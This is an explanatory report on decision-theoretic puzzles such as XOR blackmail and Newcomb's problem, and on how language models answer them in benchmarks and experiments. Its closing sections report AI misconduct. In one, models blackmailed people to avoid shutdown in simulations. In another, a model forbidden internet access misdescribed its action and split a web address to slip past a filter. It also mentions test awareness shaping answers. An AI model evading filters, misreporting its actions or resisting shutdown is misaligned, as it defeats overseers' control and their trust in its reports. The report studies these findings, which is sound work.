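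*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's more general case for ignoring threats. He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock, and that it gains nothing by building in a capacity to respond to threats. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. This exception doesn't cover the threatener who ignores predictions, because he treats every way of deciding alike. Yet an owner who behaves like a rock loses $1,000,000 to him, while one who can respond loses $1,000. Ignoring threats is a good policy only when enough threateners choose their victims by predicting how they will respond.

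Even where the norm is a good policy, an agent can follow it without having reasoned its way to it. In the same post on binding, Schwarz considers someone who commits herself in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. When the boxes appear, she carries out the plan like an automaton, without making a decision. A rule against paying extortion can work the same way. An agent who follows it may have reasoned about policies years ago and forgotten the reasoning, or a parent may have done the reasoning for her. Possibly nobody did, and the norm spread because people who held it received fewer threats. A computer program could pick it up by imitating what people write.

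A learned norm counts as policy-level reasoning only if the agent still uses the reason behind it to decide when it applies. One commenter on *Blackmail, continued*, apparently a doctor in Finland, describes patients' relatives who threaten complaints or bad press unless the doctor moves a fairly healthy patient straight into a nursing home. The doctor has not given in. In a couple of cases, what someone demanded was also the right medical decision, and the doctor went ahead but worried about the signal it sent. The doctor was therefore considering the effects of appearing to yield, not just applying a rule.

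An observer who sees only behaviour can look for cases where the norm against paying extortion applies but the reason for it does not. One is the private, unrepeatable threat from someone who ignores predictions. Refusing him prevents no threats, so an owner who understands why she usually refuses will pay him. The letter about burning money is the opposite case, because the norm doesn't cover it but the reasoning still applies. A policy-level owner refuses to burn $1,000 for the same reason she refuses to pay it.

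A refusal in the first case does not quite prove that the owner is following an unthinking rule. She might refuse to make exceptions because she can't tell which threateners ignore predictions, and any threatener would claim to be one of them. Suppose she gives probability p to meeting a threatener who ignores predictions, and otherwise expects to meet one who never threatens people who would refuse. Her policy has to be the same for both. Refusing then costs her p × $1,000,000 on average, and paying costs $1,000, so a strict rule of refusing is better only if p is below 0.1%. If the damage is $5,000, the rule is better as long as p is below 20%. Concern about impostors can therefore justify a strict rule when the damage is only a few times the demand, but rarely when it is a thousand times the demand.

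A payment in that case doesn't prove that the owner is reasoning either. She may have memorised a rule with an exception, such as "never pay, unless he would have threatened you anyway". She would then refuse the selective predictor and pay the one who threatens everyone, exactly as a policy-level owner does. Intermediate error rates can distinguish the two kinds of owner. If the observer tells a policy-level owner that the predictor wrongly threatens 0.05% of the people who would refuse, and later changes the figure to 0.2%, she switches from refusing to paying. The error rate at which she switches also depends on the damage. The memorised rule includes neither the error rate nor the damage, so it gives an owner no basis for switching when they change.

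## Which further choices would separate the remaining explanations?

An owner who refuses the standard letter may follow CDT, reason about policies, have a rule against paying or doubt the letter. An observer can narrow this down by giving her a few more problems for which these explanations predict different choices.

### Two full boxes

Presenting the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem along with the letter would separate the theories, because each gives a different pair of answers to the two problems. In this version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 in box A.

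| Theory | Standard letter | Two full boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Takes both |
| CDT | Refuses | Takes both |
| FDT | Refuses | Takes only B |

Fiona, the FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares, reasons about the full boxes as she does about the letter. When she imagines the output "take both", she imagines that the predictor foresaw it and probably left B empty.

An accurate predictor makes this test hard to run because she rarely shows two full boxes to an agent who would take both. At 99% accuracy, only one such agent in a hundred sees them, and at 100% none do. A less accurate predictor solves this problem. If she is right 60% of the time, 40% of the agents who would take both still find B full. Leaving A behind remains the better policy, returning $600,400 on average against $401,000 for taking both (assuming that everyone takes both when B is empty).

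The observer should tell the agent that the predictor has already filled both boxes and that the agent is looking at them now. Asking agents in advance what they would do if they saw two full boxes spoils the test, because EDT and CDT agents would both bind themselves to leave A behind if they could do so before the prediction. An EDT agent would do so even after the prediction, as long as it had not yet looked into the boxes.

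An EDT agent would even pay not to learn what is in box B. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is opaque and the experimenters will reveal its contents unless the agent pays them $1. The agent knows that it will take both boxes if it learns what is in B, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. With a 99% accurate predictor, it expects about $11,000 if it looks and about $990,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. A CDT agent pays nothing, since it takes both boxes either way and the fee can't change what is in them. An FDT agent also pays nothing, because it would take only box B even if it saw the million inside. An offer like this can identify an EDT agent without a demand for money tied to bad news.

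Taking only box B doesn't prove policy-level reasoning either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the transparent boxes with a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. She will drive him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as exactly equivalent, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. One explanation Yudkowsky and Soares offer is that the hitchhiker's case has moral overtones, since a passenger who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved his life. A hitchhiker may therefore pay out of gratitude or honesty.

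Such motives are less likely to affect the choice about the boxes, but someone might still leave the $1,000 out of gratitude for the million. The observer can check this by adding a case in which a donor fills both boxes for everybody without predicting anything. A policy-level agent takes both boxes in that case, while a grateful one may leave the $1,000 again.

### A prize for receiving the letter

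The boxes don't involve a demand for money, so an owner's choice there can't show why she refuses one. She might reason about policies when she faces the boxes but follow a rule when she reads the letter. A more direct test would keep the demand but make paying the better policy.

The prize letter, a case constructed for this report, separates the remaining explanations. The standard letter is unchanged, but a third party gives $2,000 to anyone who receives it, whether or not they pay the sender. The owner and the predictor both know about the prize from the start.

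In the exchange MIRI published, Soares says the owner is deciding whether to spend $1,000 to make sure the letter comes only when her house is sound. She gains nothing by this with the standard letter. But the prize makes letters worth having, and an owner who would pay gets many more of them.

| Policy | Chance of a letter | Gain from each letter | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 90% | $2,000 − $1,000 = $1,000 | $900 |
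| Refuse | 10% | $2,000 | $200 |

Termites cost $100,000 on average under either policy, so they don't affect the comparison. An owner who decides by comparing policies pays, and is $700 better off on average than if she refused.

A CDT owner still refuses, because by the time she reads the letter the prize is hers whatever she does, and paying would cost her $1,000. An owner with a rule against giving in to such demands also refuses, since the sender's demand has not changed. An owner who uses updating EDT pays after the prize letter, as she does after the standard one, but paying after the standard letter already distinguishes her from a policy-level owner.

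The size of the prize matters. If it is B dollars, the two policies are equally good when

0.9 × (B − 1,000) = 0.1 × B

which gives B = $1,125. A policy-level owner refuses for a smaller prize and pays for a larger one. With a prior chance of termites t and a demand D, the break-even prize is

B = D × (1 − t) / (1 − 2t)

as long as t is below one half. If termites are more likely than that, refusers receive at least as many letters as payers, and no prize can make paying worthwhile.

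The observer can use this formula to check whether the owner is comparing policies. With a $2,000 prize, an owner who compares them should pay when the prior chance of termites is 30% and refuse when it is 40%, because the better policy changes at one third. An EDT owner pays in both cases, and a CDT owner refuses in both. An owner who has only memorised an answer has no reason to change it from one case to the other.

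An agent is harder to classify if it updates on the letter before it works out what depends on its decision procedure. *Termite dilemma* describes FDT agents who infer from the letter that they have termites. Suppose that such an owner treats the termites as fixed but lets the letter's arrival vary with her decision. If her procedure's output were "pay", no letter would come and she would miss the $2,000 prize. She therefore refuses, although she was indifferent with the standard letter, which offers no prize.

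Her refusal depends on her having expected to refuse. If she had beforehand given herself more than about an 18% chance of paying, the letter would leave her chance of termites below one third, and paying would look better to her. The observer should ask such an owner what she expected to do before treating her refusal as a sign of CDT.

The prize letter also requires more trust than the standard letter. A policy-level owner who is offered $2,000 pays only if she thinks the predictor is right more than about 71% of the time. If she instead suspects that the sender is a fraud who writes to everybody, she pays only if she gives him at least a 59% chance of being honest, because there is little point in paying for letters that would come whatever her policy. An EDT owner pays the standard letter even if she gives the sender only a 1% chance of being honest.

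The observer can offset moderate doubt with a bigger prize. An owner who thinks there is a 10% chance the sender is honest should pay once the prize exceeds about $12,400. The larger prize does not change what a CDT owner or one with a strict rule does.

An owner may also pay after getting the prize letter for reasons unrelated to policy. She may have misread it and think that she gets the $2,000 only if she pays, so the observer should ask whether she would keep it after refusing. Or she may understand the terms but feel that she can spare $1,000 after gaining $2,000. To test for this, the observer can offer a version in which every owner in town gets $2,000, with or without a letter. Letters then have no value in themselves, so a policy-level owner goes back to refusing, while an owner who paid because she felt rich will probably pay again.

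### A letter that nobody should pay

Some people pay because someone asked them to, or because they think paying will get rid of the termites. The reversed letter can identify them. An honest predictor writes it only if the owner has termites and will pay, or has no termites and will refuse.

An EDT owner now refuses because she expects to lose $1,001,000 if she pays and nothing if she refuses. A CDT owner refuses because paying costs $1,000 and changes nothing else. A policy of paying loses $100,100 on average, since the owner pays in the 10% of cases with termites, while a policy of refusing loses $100,000. Owners who doubt the letter or never pay such demands also refuse.

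Since every theory recommends refusing, a payment suggests that the owner has misread the rule, expects a cure or pays whoever asks. She may also have skimmed the letter and mistaken it for the standard one. The observer can separate these explanations by asking her, before she chooses, which owners receive the letter.

A refusal of the reversed letter is most useful when the same owner has paid the standard one. In the earlier example where a third of the supposed EDT owners would really pay almost anyone, the probability that an owner who paid follows updating EDT was about 59%. If the owner then refuses the reversed letter, that probability rises to about 83%, assuming slips are independent and equally common in both problems.

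### Taking out the extortionist

An owner may refuse the standard letter because it feels like extortion. The earlier letter about burning money removed the sender's profit, but the sender still had some purpose of his own. A fully neutral retelling removes the sender too.

Suppose a town installs a machine that inspects houses and predicts what their owners will do. It prints a notice for an owner if and only if exactly one of two statements is true: her house has termites, or she will shred $1,000 of her own money when she reads the notice. Nobody receives the money or hopes to frighten her into giving it up.

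As with the letter about burning money, only an EDT owner shreds the money. If an owner shreds the money but refuses the letter, she probably refused because of something about the demand or its sender.

Some changes of story leave the norm in place. Soares and Fallenstein's original version used a stock-market scandal and much larger sums, but a researcher still asks the agent for money. The smoking case that Casper describes comes closer to removing the norm, because its honest predictor asks for nothing. Even so, Casper argues that smoking is right there because a good policy should not be vulnerable to this kind of extortion. If a writer on decision theory can apply the word "extortion" to a case like that, an ordinary reader may do the same with the machine's notice, so the observer should ask whether the reader saw it as a demand.

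The neutral notice can also come with a prize. If a charity gives $2,000 to everyone who receives the notice, a policy-level owner shreds $1,000, while a CDT owner keeps the $1,000. This choice can show how a person with a rule against extortion decides when her rule doesn't apply.

Many people dislike destroying money, so an EDT owner in the retelling might refuse because shredding banknotes seems wasteful or absurd. The observer could ask for a day of pointless work instead, or first check whether she would shred $1,000 when doing so would clearly save her more than that.

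### Paying to rig a signal

Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case, Torture, that has neither a letter nor a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private and will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he sits in a cell through two rounds, and a light flashes in each. If the coin landed heads, the light is green 90% of the time and red 10%. If it landed tails, these figures are reversed.

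Whenever John sees a red light, he can pay $1 to rig the device to flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time the light is red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

If John supposes that he doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he supposes that he does pay, there are two possible sequences:

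- Red, then red. The second light is meaningless because he rigged it, so the first light alone counts and the chance of torture is 90%.
- Green, then red. The two lights are equally reliable and cancel out, so the chance of torture is 50%.

John can't rule out the second sequence, so his overall chance of torture is below 90% if he pays. An EDT agent that cares far more about torture than about a dollar therefore pays. CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar, because neither John's act nor his decision procedure affects the coin. Comparing policies in advance also favors keeping the dollar, because a policy of paying costs John $1.09 on average and leaves his chance of torture at 50%.

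Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who subscribes to a service that warns her of each attack a day ahead. For an extra fee, the company will send false warnings at random. Each warning would then be less alarming, but she would have just as many headaches. EDT doesn't recommend paying this fee for the sake of future warnings. But on the day a warning comes, she would be glad to learn that she had already paid it. John pays now because his payment is evidence that he paid earlier.

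The argument depends on John's self-locating credences, or his degrees of belief about where he is in the sequence of events. Some philosophers hold that what he sees now can change his beliefs about the coin only by ruling out complete histories, a view known as the Relevance Limiting Thesis. On that view, he learns from the red light only that at least one of the two lights is red. The chance of this is 59% whether or not he pays, and his chance of torture is about 84% in both cases. An EDT agent who accepts the thesis keeps the dollar.

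Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject the thesis, but they also give a version that works whether or not the thesis is true. A second coin decides which round has a bright light and which a dim one, so John never has the same experience twice. On all the major views about self-locating belief, his chance of torture is then about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. For readers who think memory loss is a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike.

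Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, also uses memory loss against EDT. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss decides whether experimenters wake a woman once or twice, and they erase her memory of the first waking. "Halfers" think she should still give heads a probability of one half when she wakes. Other writers had argued that EDT protects halfers from a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Conitzer uses a variant of the problem to construct a Dutch book against halfers who follow EDT.

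Torture can reveal an EDT agent that refused to pay the letter because it doubted the predictor. The coin and unreliable light are easy to believe in, and the only prediction is John's own view of what he does when he sees red. But the case may miss an EDT agent that also requires its choices to pass a ratification test. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this requirement would plausibly change the verdict in Torture, whereas paying the standard letter passes the test. Such an agent could therefore pay the letter but keep its dollar in Torture.

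The case also still involves captors, so an agent with a rule against giving money to people who threaten it may refuse for that reason, even if it otherwise follows EDT. A medical version would remove the threat and keep the same probabilities as John's case. A patient has an even chance of a serious illness, and a clinic tests her twice with a 90% reliable test, under a sedative that erases her memory of each test. After a positive result, she can pay $1 to make the machine read positive from then on.

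### What each explanation predicts

The table covers these problems and the indiscriminate threat from the discussion of extortion, where the threatener ignores predictions. The agent is assumed to understand each problem and, except in the row for disbelief, to believe the story. "Policy-level reasoning" again includes evidential agents that choose a policy in advance. For the neutral notice, "pays" means that the owner shreds her money.

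| Explanation | Standard letter | Two full boxes | Prize letter | Reversed letter | Neutral notice | Torture | Indiscriminate threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating EDT | Pays | Both | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| CDT | Refuses | Both | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Policy-level reasoning | Refuses | Only B | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
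| Rule-based refusal | Refuses | Depends | Refuses | Refuses | Depends | Depends | Refuses |
| Disbelief | Refuses | Both | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Depends | Refuses |
| Plain compliance | Pays | Depends | Pays | Pays | Depends | Depends | Pays |

"Depends" means that the explanation doesn't determine the choice. A rule against paying extortion doesn't apply to the boxes, so an owner who follows it must decide about them in some other way. Disbelief in predictors doesn't settle what to do about John's lights. An agent that updates before it tracks dependence has no separate row because, like a CDT agent, it takes both boxes and usually refuses the prize letter.

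Suppose an owner refuses the standard and reversed letters, takes only box B, pays the prize letter and pays the indiscriminate threatener. Policy-level reasoning is the only listed explanation that fits all five answers. Her refusal of the standard letter counts against EDT, and her payments count against a strict rule and disbelief. With the error rates and starting probabilities of the earlier worked example, paying the prize letter after refusing the standard letter raises the probability of policy-level reasoning from about 28% to about 83%.

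Another owner refuses all three letters and takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT would. But she also refuses the indiscriminate threatener, shreds her money when the machine prints a notice, and pays $1 in the medical version of Torture. None of these three choices fits CDT. A likely explanation is that she follows a rule against giving in to demands when somebody asks her for money, and reasons evidentially otherwise.

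Disbelief and CDT remain hard to tell apart. A person who doubts predictors but takes threats seriously gives the same answers as a CDT agent everywhere except possibly in Torture. To distinguish them, the observer has to ask what probabilities the person assigns.

### What the answers leave open

FDT and updateless EDT have the same entry in every column of the table. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski writes that he had long considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. He changed his mind because an EDT agent that chooses its policy at the start also refuses to pay. He then looked for a problem where choosing a policy early would not help.

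His example has equal numbers of two kinds of robot. One kind enjoys smoking and values it at +10, while the other finds it slightly wasteful and values it at −1. A hunter has a list of the robots that enjoy smoking and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot scores its options by its own preferences but cannot tell which kind it is.

A CDT robot that enjoys smoking smokes, because smoking doesn't change the list. An EDT robot treats smoking as a sign that it is on the list. Demski calculates that in equilibrium, EDT robots that enjoy smoking do it only slightly more often than they would through random slips alone, about one and a half times as often with his numbers. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robots have no position to choose from in which they know less. FDT presumably recommends smoking, as it does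 in Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis of the original smoking lesion problem, where Fiona doesn't know her own preferences either.

Demski admits that nobody should design an agent this way, but he thinks its ignorance is a realistic model of how people relate to their own values. A commenter replies that the same ignorance can also lead CDT to the wrong choice. In the commenter's version, smoking is worthwhile only for a robot that is about to die, and a CDT robot abstains. The commenter blames the design, because the robot scores outcomes with preferences it isn't sure it has. Another commenter thinks the CDT robot is right to abstain, given what it knows.

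A simpler way to separate updateless EDT from FDT is to make the owner's policy weak evidence about whether her house has termites, as in the earlier example where termites are slightly rarer among people who would pay. An updateless EDT owner then pays when she receives the standard letter, and an FDT owner refuses.

Someone who has read Yudkowsky and Soares can refuse the letter and take only box B because she remembers that these are FDT's answers, yet she may not reason that way about an unfamiliar choice. Recall helps less with the prize letter because the remembered answer, "refuse", is wrong for a policy-level owner when the prize is large enough. Prizes of $1,050 and $1,250, on either side of the break-even point, are a better check than the $2,000 version alone.

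Even correct answers to both don't show how the owner would act with her own money. A follower of CDT who knows the literature can work out what FDT recommends and report it without accepting it. The observer should ask what she will do, not which answer is rational, and attach real payments where possible. The sums can be small as long as the prize stays above the break-even point for the owner's stated trust in the predictor.

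Each new problem can also introduce a motive that the standard letter didn't involve. An owner who receives the prize letter may pay because she is grateful to the sender for the $2,000. The version in which everyone receives the money doesn't test for this, since she no longer has the sender to thank. A better control keeps the prize tied to the letter but has the sender write to everybody, whatever he expects them to do. Being willing to pay then doesn't make an owner more likely to get a letter, so a policy-level owner refuses, while a grateful one still has a reason to pay.

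## What have tests of language models shown so far?

Language models are programs trained to predict text and used in chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. They are easy to test with the letter because an experimenter can send it thousands of times, each time in a fresh conversation. Researchers have included the letter in a larger set of questions for models, but nobody appears to have published how often any model pays. The evidence so far is one published answer, overall scores on the larger set and several tests with related puzzles.

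### One published answer

When given the stock-market version of the problem, Claude Mythos 5 answered that the agent should not pay. Anthropic reports this in its *System Card* (2026), which describes the safety and abilities of Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two models share one trained network, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use.

The model's written reasoning contains three grounds for refusing. The first is that paying has no causal effect on the scandal. The second is that a policy of refusing has a lower total expected loss than a policy of paying. The third is Lewis's complaint about managing the news. The reasoning then identifies the problem as XOR blackmail, names the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, and adds "The expected answer: No."

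Since all of this favours refusing, the reasoning doesn't show which part determined the answer. Mythos 5 may have compared the policies and acted on the result, or it may have worked out which answer the question's author wanted. The question made that answer easier to guess by introducing the problem as one "from the literature". The model's attribution is also slightly wrong, because the stock-market version comes from Soares and Fallenstein. This suggests that the model recognised the structure of the problem and recalled its best-known source.

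Anthropic printed the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses. The company also says the answer may partly result from the model's awareness that it was being tested.

### What DTBench measures

The question comes from the Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench), which a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes benchmark results, describes it as a set of 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision gives evidence about what similar agents do. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second expert checked every answer.

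Of these questions, 407 test capability and have correct answers, for example by asking what CDT recommends in a given situation. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of these 407 right, while random guessing would get 40%. If a model this capable refuses to pay, it is probably not because it misunderstood the problem.

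The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. They have no agreed answers, so Epoch AI leaves them out of the score but records how often each model's answers match EDT. An observer of the letter needs to tell EDT from FDT, but most of the problems used to calculate this share separate CDT from the other theories. The table shows this for five well-known cases. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its copy each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

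| Problem | Updating EDT | CDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Takes both | Take one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Disputed | Smokes | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Pay |
| Standard letter | Pays | Refuses | Refuse |

The DTBench researchers made the same point in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model. They wrote that EDT will almost always agree with FDT on this dataset. The exceptions are a few cases such as the letter, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. (In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have paid a large prize, but only to an agent it predicted would hand over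 the money after tails.) If five of the 130 questions were of this kind, a model that followed FDT perfectly would still give updating EDT's answer about 96% of the time. A model with a high "evidential" score could therefore be following either theory, and could either pay or refuse when it receives the letter.

Anthropic tried to get around this by reading what Mythos 5 wrote. In 102 transcripts, the model explicitly considered what FDT or a related theory would recommend. It concluded that FDT agreed with EDT in 90 of them, and it always chose their shared answer. It concluded that FDT agreed with CDT in the other 12, and it chose FDT's answer in 10 of those. Mythos 5 followed its own reading of FDT in 100 of the 102 cases, and could have matched EDT in at most 92. Anthropic suggests that its models may really be moving towards FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the questions.

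This is better evidence than the score alone, but no human expert had labelled what FDT recommends on each question, so the count relies on the model's own interpretation. The count also leaves out every transcript in which the model didn't discuss FDT, and a model that has just stated what a theory recommends may be more inclined to choose that answer.

The pattern is less clear for the earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. In one of the comments, Cooper examined 17 questions on which it didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all recommend the same answer, so the model departed from all three. Updating EDT differs from the updateless theories on only two of the 17. Most of the model's disagreement with EDT was therefore not a sign that it was following FDT.

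Cooper had already set aside another 16 questions because they also test things besides the choice of theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more in line with CDT than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, although a model could answer "no" simply on the grounds that the assistant has no duty to warn anyone. The team plans to add more questions that separate EDT from UDT, to measure updatelessness separately.

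### Capability and the rejection of CDT

More capable models tend to reject CDT more often. Oesterheld and colleagues reported this in 2024, and Anthropic reproduced the result with its recent models. Anthropic also found that both capability and agreement with EDT rise when a model spends more computation on a question.

The DTBench team later compared how strongly scores on the capability questions correlate with rejection of CDT across companies. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, where 1 would be a perfect rising line, and about 0.55 among OpenAI's. It is 0.8 for all models together and falls only to 0.78 when Anthropic's are left out.

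DTBench grouped questions about the same scenario and found that a model's overall capability still predicted its attitude toward CDT after accounting for how well it understood that scenario. This counts against the explanation that all models lean against CDT to the same degree and the more capable ones just make fewer mistakes in acting on that leaning.

However, the correlation can't show that better reasoning leads models away from CDT. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts rejection of CDT as well as capability does, with a correlation of 0.97 for both. Newer models also differ from older ones in their training text, their later training and the amount of decision theory they were trained on, and any of these could affect their attitudes. Two untested suggestions from forum commenters are that Anthropic's models are trained on more text from decision-theory forums,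 and that other companies' models pick up some of the same views by training on Claude's output.

The correlation is even less informative about how a model will respond to the letter. A model that switches from CDT to updating EDT starts to pay, while one that switches from CDT to FDT keeps refusing.

### Training a model towards CDT

An experiment published in August 2026 changed a model's attitudes directly. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. The training consisted of twin prisoner's dilemmas. In one, two vendors who were copies of the same model each decided whether to cooperate by holding their prices or defect by cutting them. Each earned 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 points and the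 other lost 1.

The model answered each problem 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average points against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far that score was above or below the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperating answer is scored against seven that cooperate and eight that defect, and averages −0.07 points. Each defecting answer is scored against eight that cooperate and seven that defect, and averages 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so the training strengthens defection and weakens cooperation, even though each answer would earn 1 point if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

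After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, based on 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The net shift of 22 answers was about a third of those that had agreed only with EDT before the training.

The researchers caution that they chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and that no company is likely to train a model on problems so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. But their result shows that training a model on choices can change what it says about abstract theory, without anyone arguing for the theory.

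The letter would have been a poor way to detect this change. Apart from CDT, Kimi mostly favored FDT and UDT before the training, and a model that moves from either of these to CDT refuses to pay both before and after the change.

For comparison, the researchers also asked two other models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which theory is correct. Each named FDT in all 100 samples. This fits the DTBench team's impression that models usually prefer FDT or UDT to updating EDT when asked outright. The result is strong evidence of how these models answer that question, but it doesn't show that they use FDT when they make decisions.

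### Informal tests with older puzzles

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (jacktlab, 2025) reported that every model in an informal test took one box. Another writer repeated the test in early 2026 with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven took one box.

The second test also asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer, and the other six all chose to smoke, although Kimi K2.5 had little confidence in its answer. The writer concluded that the models seem closest to FDT, which recommends both choices. Together, the two choices count against CDT, but an EDT agent that uses the tickle defence would also make them. For this reason, DTBench contains very few problems like the smoking lesion.

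In the same test, the writer also asked whether the models would change their answer if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Taking box B alone is then worth more on average only if the predictor is right over 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 assumed 99% accuracy, worked out that taking both boxes was better and switched. Grok 4 reached similar figures, about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, but still chose one box. At those figures, taking both boxes is better under both EDT and FDT, so Grok's answer fits neither theory. Grok seems to have followed a rule of taking one box even though the reason for the rule no longer applied.

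The design was too weak to support firm conclusions. The writer questioned each model in ordinary chat windows, with only a few repeats, and asked about the smoking and box problems in the same conversation. The writer used their own accounts for two of the models, which might have affected the answers, though a later check without the accounts gave about the same results. The writer also asked for "personal answers" and accepts that the word "personal" may have strongly influenced the responses. Small changes of wording can matter even with a newer model. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the default wording and one box when it was told to ignore what philosophers think.

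### What a model says and what it does

A model can endorse a theory, give that theory's answer to a well-known puzzle and still act differently when it has a task to carry out. A company may train these behaviours separately. jacktlab suggests that an agent's testimony might not predict its choice, because an agent facing an unreliable predictor gains by praising one-boxing in public and then taking both boxes. jacktlab also asks how testimony differs from action in a program that only produces text. They differ in practice when the model controls something, since a message that sends a payment has effects that an opinion about payments does not.

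*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* comes closest to testing conduct. It had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was to them. Six behaved roughly as EDT would suggest. They defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of runs, and never at 100%.

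The last result is hard to explain by any decision theory, because the case for cooperating with a copy is strongest when the copy is exact. Framing also affected the choices. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities, and three cooperated when they learned only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. None of this contradicts the finding that other models name FDT every time, but it does show that a model's choice in a game can depend on features that its favoured theory would ignore. The players also had nothing real to gain or lose.

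A model can behave differently depending on whether it thinks a situation is real. In the simulations for Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Willison quotes the finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its reasoning stated that the scenario was real. The model itself judged which scenarios were real, so some other difference between them might explain part of the gap. In XOR blackmail the model receives the threat instead of making it, but its response to the letter could also depend on whether it thinks the situation is real. The same model may give the textbook refusal when it recognises a philosophy puzzle, but pay when it is looking after a client's account because the possible loss is so large.

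Reading the model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, forbidden to access the internet, wrote that it was just checking whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into pieces that a filter wouldn't recognise. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described this as a deliberate trick. Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions can be made up, but the command fits this one better than it fits the model's own explanation.

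### Learning the answer from forums

Much of the writing about the letter comes from MIRI and LessWrong, where most people who discuss the problem favour refusing. A model trained on these discussions can learn that "don't pay" follows a description of the letter, and it can learn to reproduce the argument about policies that appears on the same pages. A fluent explanation is therefore only weak evidence that a model has worked out the argument, because a model repeating it from its training data is nearly as likely to give one.

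Some signs suggest that models draw on this material. A reader of the 2025 one-boxing test noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", which is the usual name on LessWrong but not one that most philosophers would use. The models also all took one box, which is closer to the prevailing view on LessWrong than to the spread of views among philosophers. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 39% chose both boxes, the largest share for any answer. But none of the models mentioned FDT or UDT, which is surprising if they were repeating LessWrong. They may also have taken one box because they found the argument for it convincing.

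The Kimi experiment produced a more direct sign. Before the training, the model never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour there, it answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after. Although both questions concern the same act, mentioning the forum was enough to bring back the forum's answer, and in its written reasoning the model seemed to talk itself into agreeing.

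A model may recall the policy argument from a forum and still reason correctly with it in a new case, just as someone who learned long division at school can divide new numbers. Mythos 5's answer to the stock-market letter is compatible with this. Failing to change the answer when the numbers change, as Grok did with the $1,001 prize, would be evidence against genuine use of the argument.

### What a sound test of the letter needs

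A test should describe the letter in terms the model is unlikely to have seen, without termites, scandals, predictors or round sums of money. For example, a model might manage deliveries for a shipping firm and receive a notice from an auditor who has studied its past behaviour. The auditor sends the notice only if either the cargo has spoiled or the model will spend 40 credits relabelling the crates when it reads the notice, but not both. The model should also receive the familiar version in a separate conversation. If it refuses to pay in the familiar version but relabels the crates, its refusal probably depended on recognising the puzzle.

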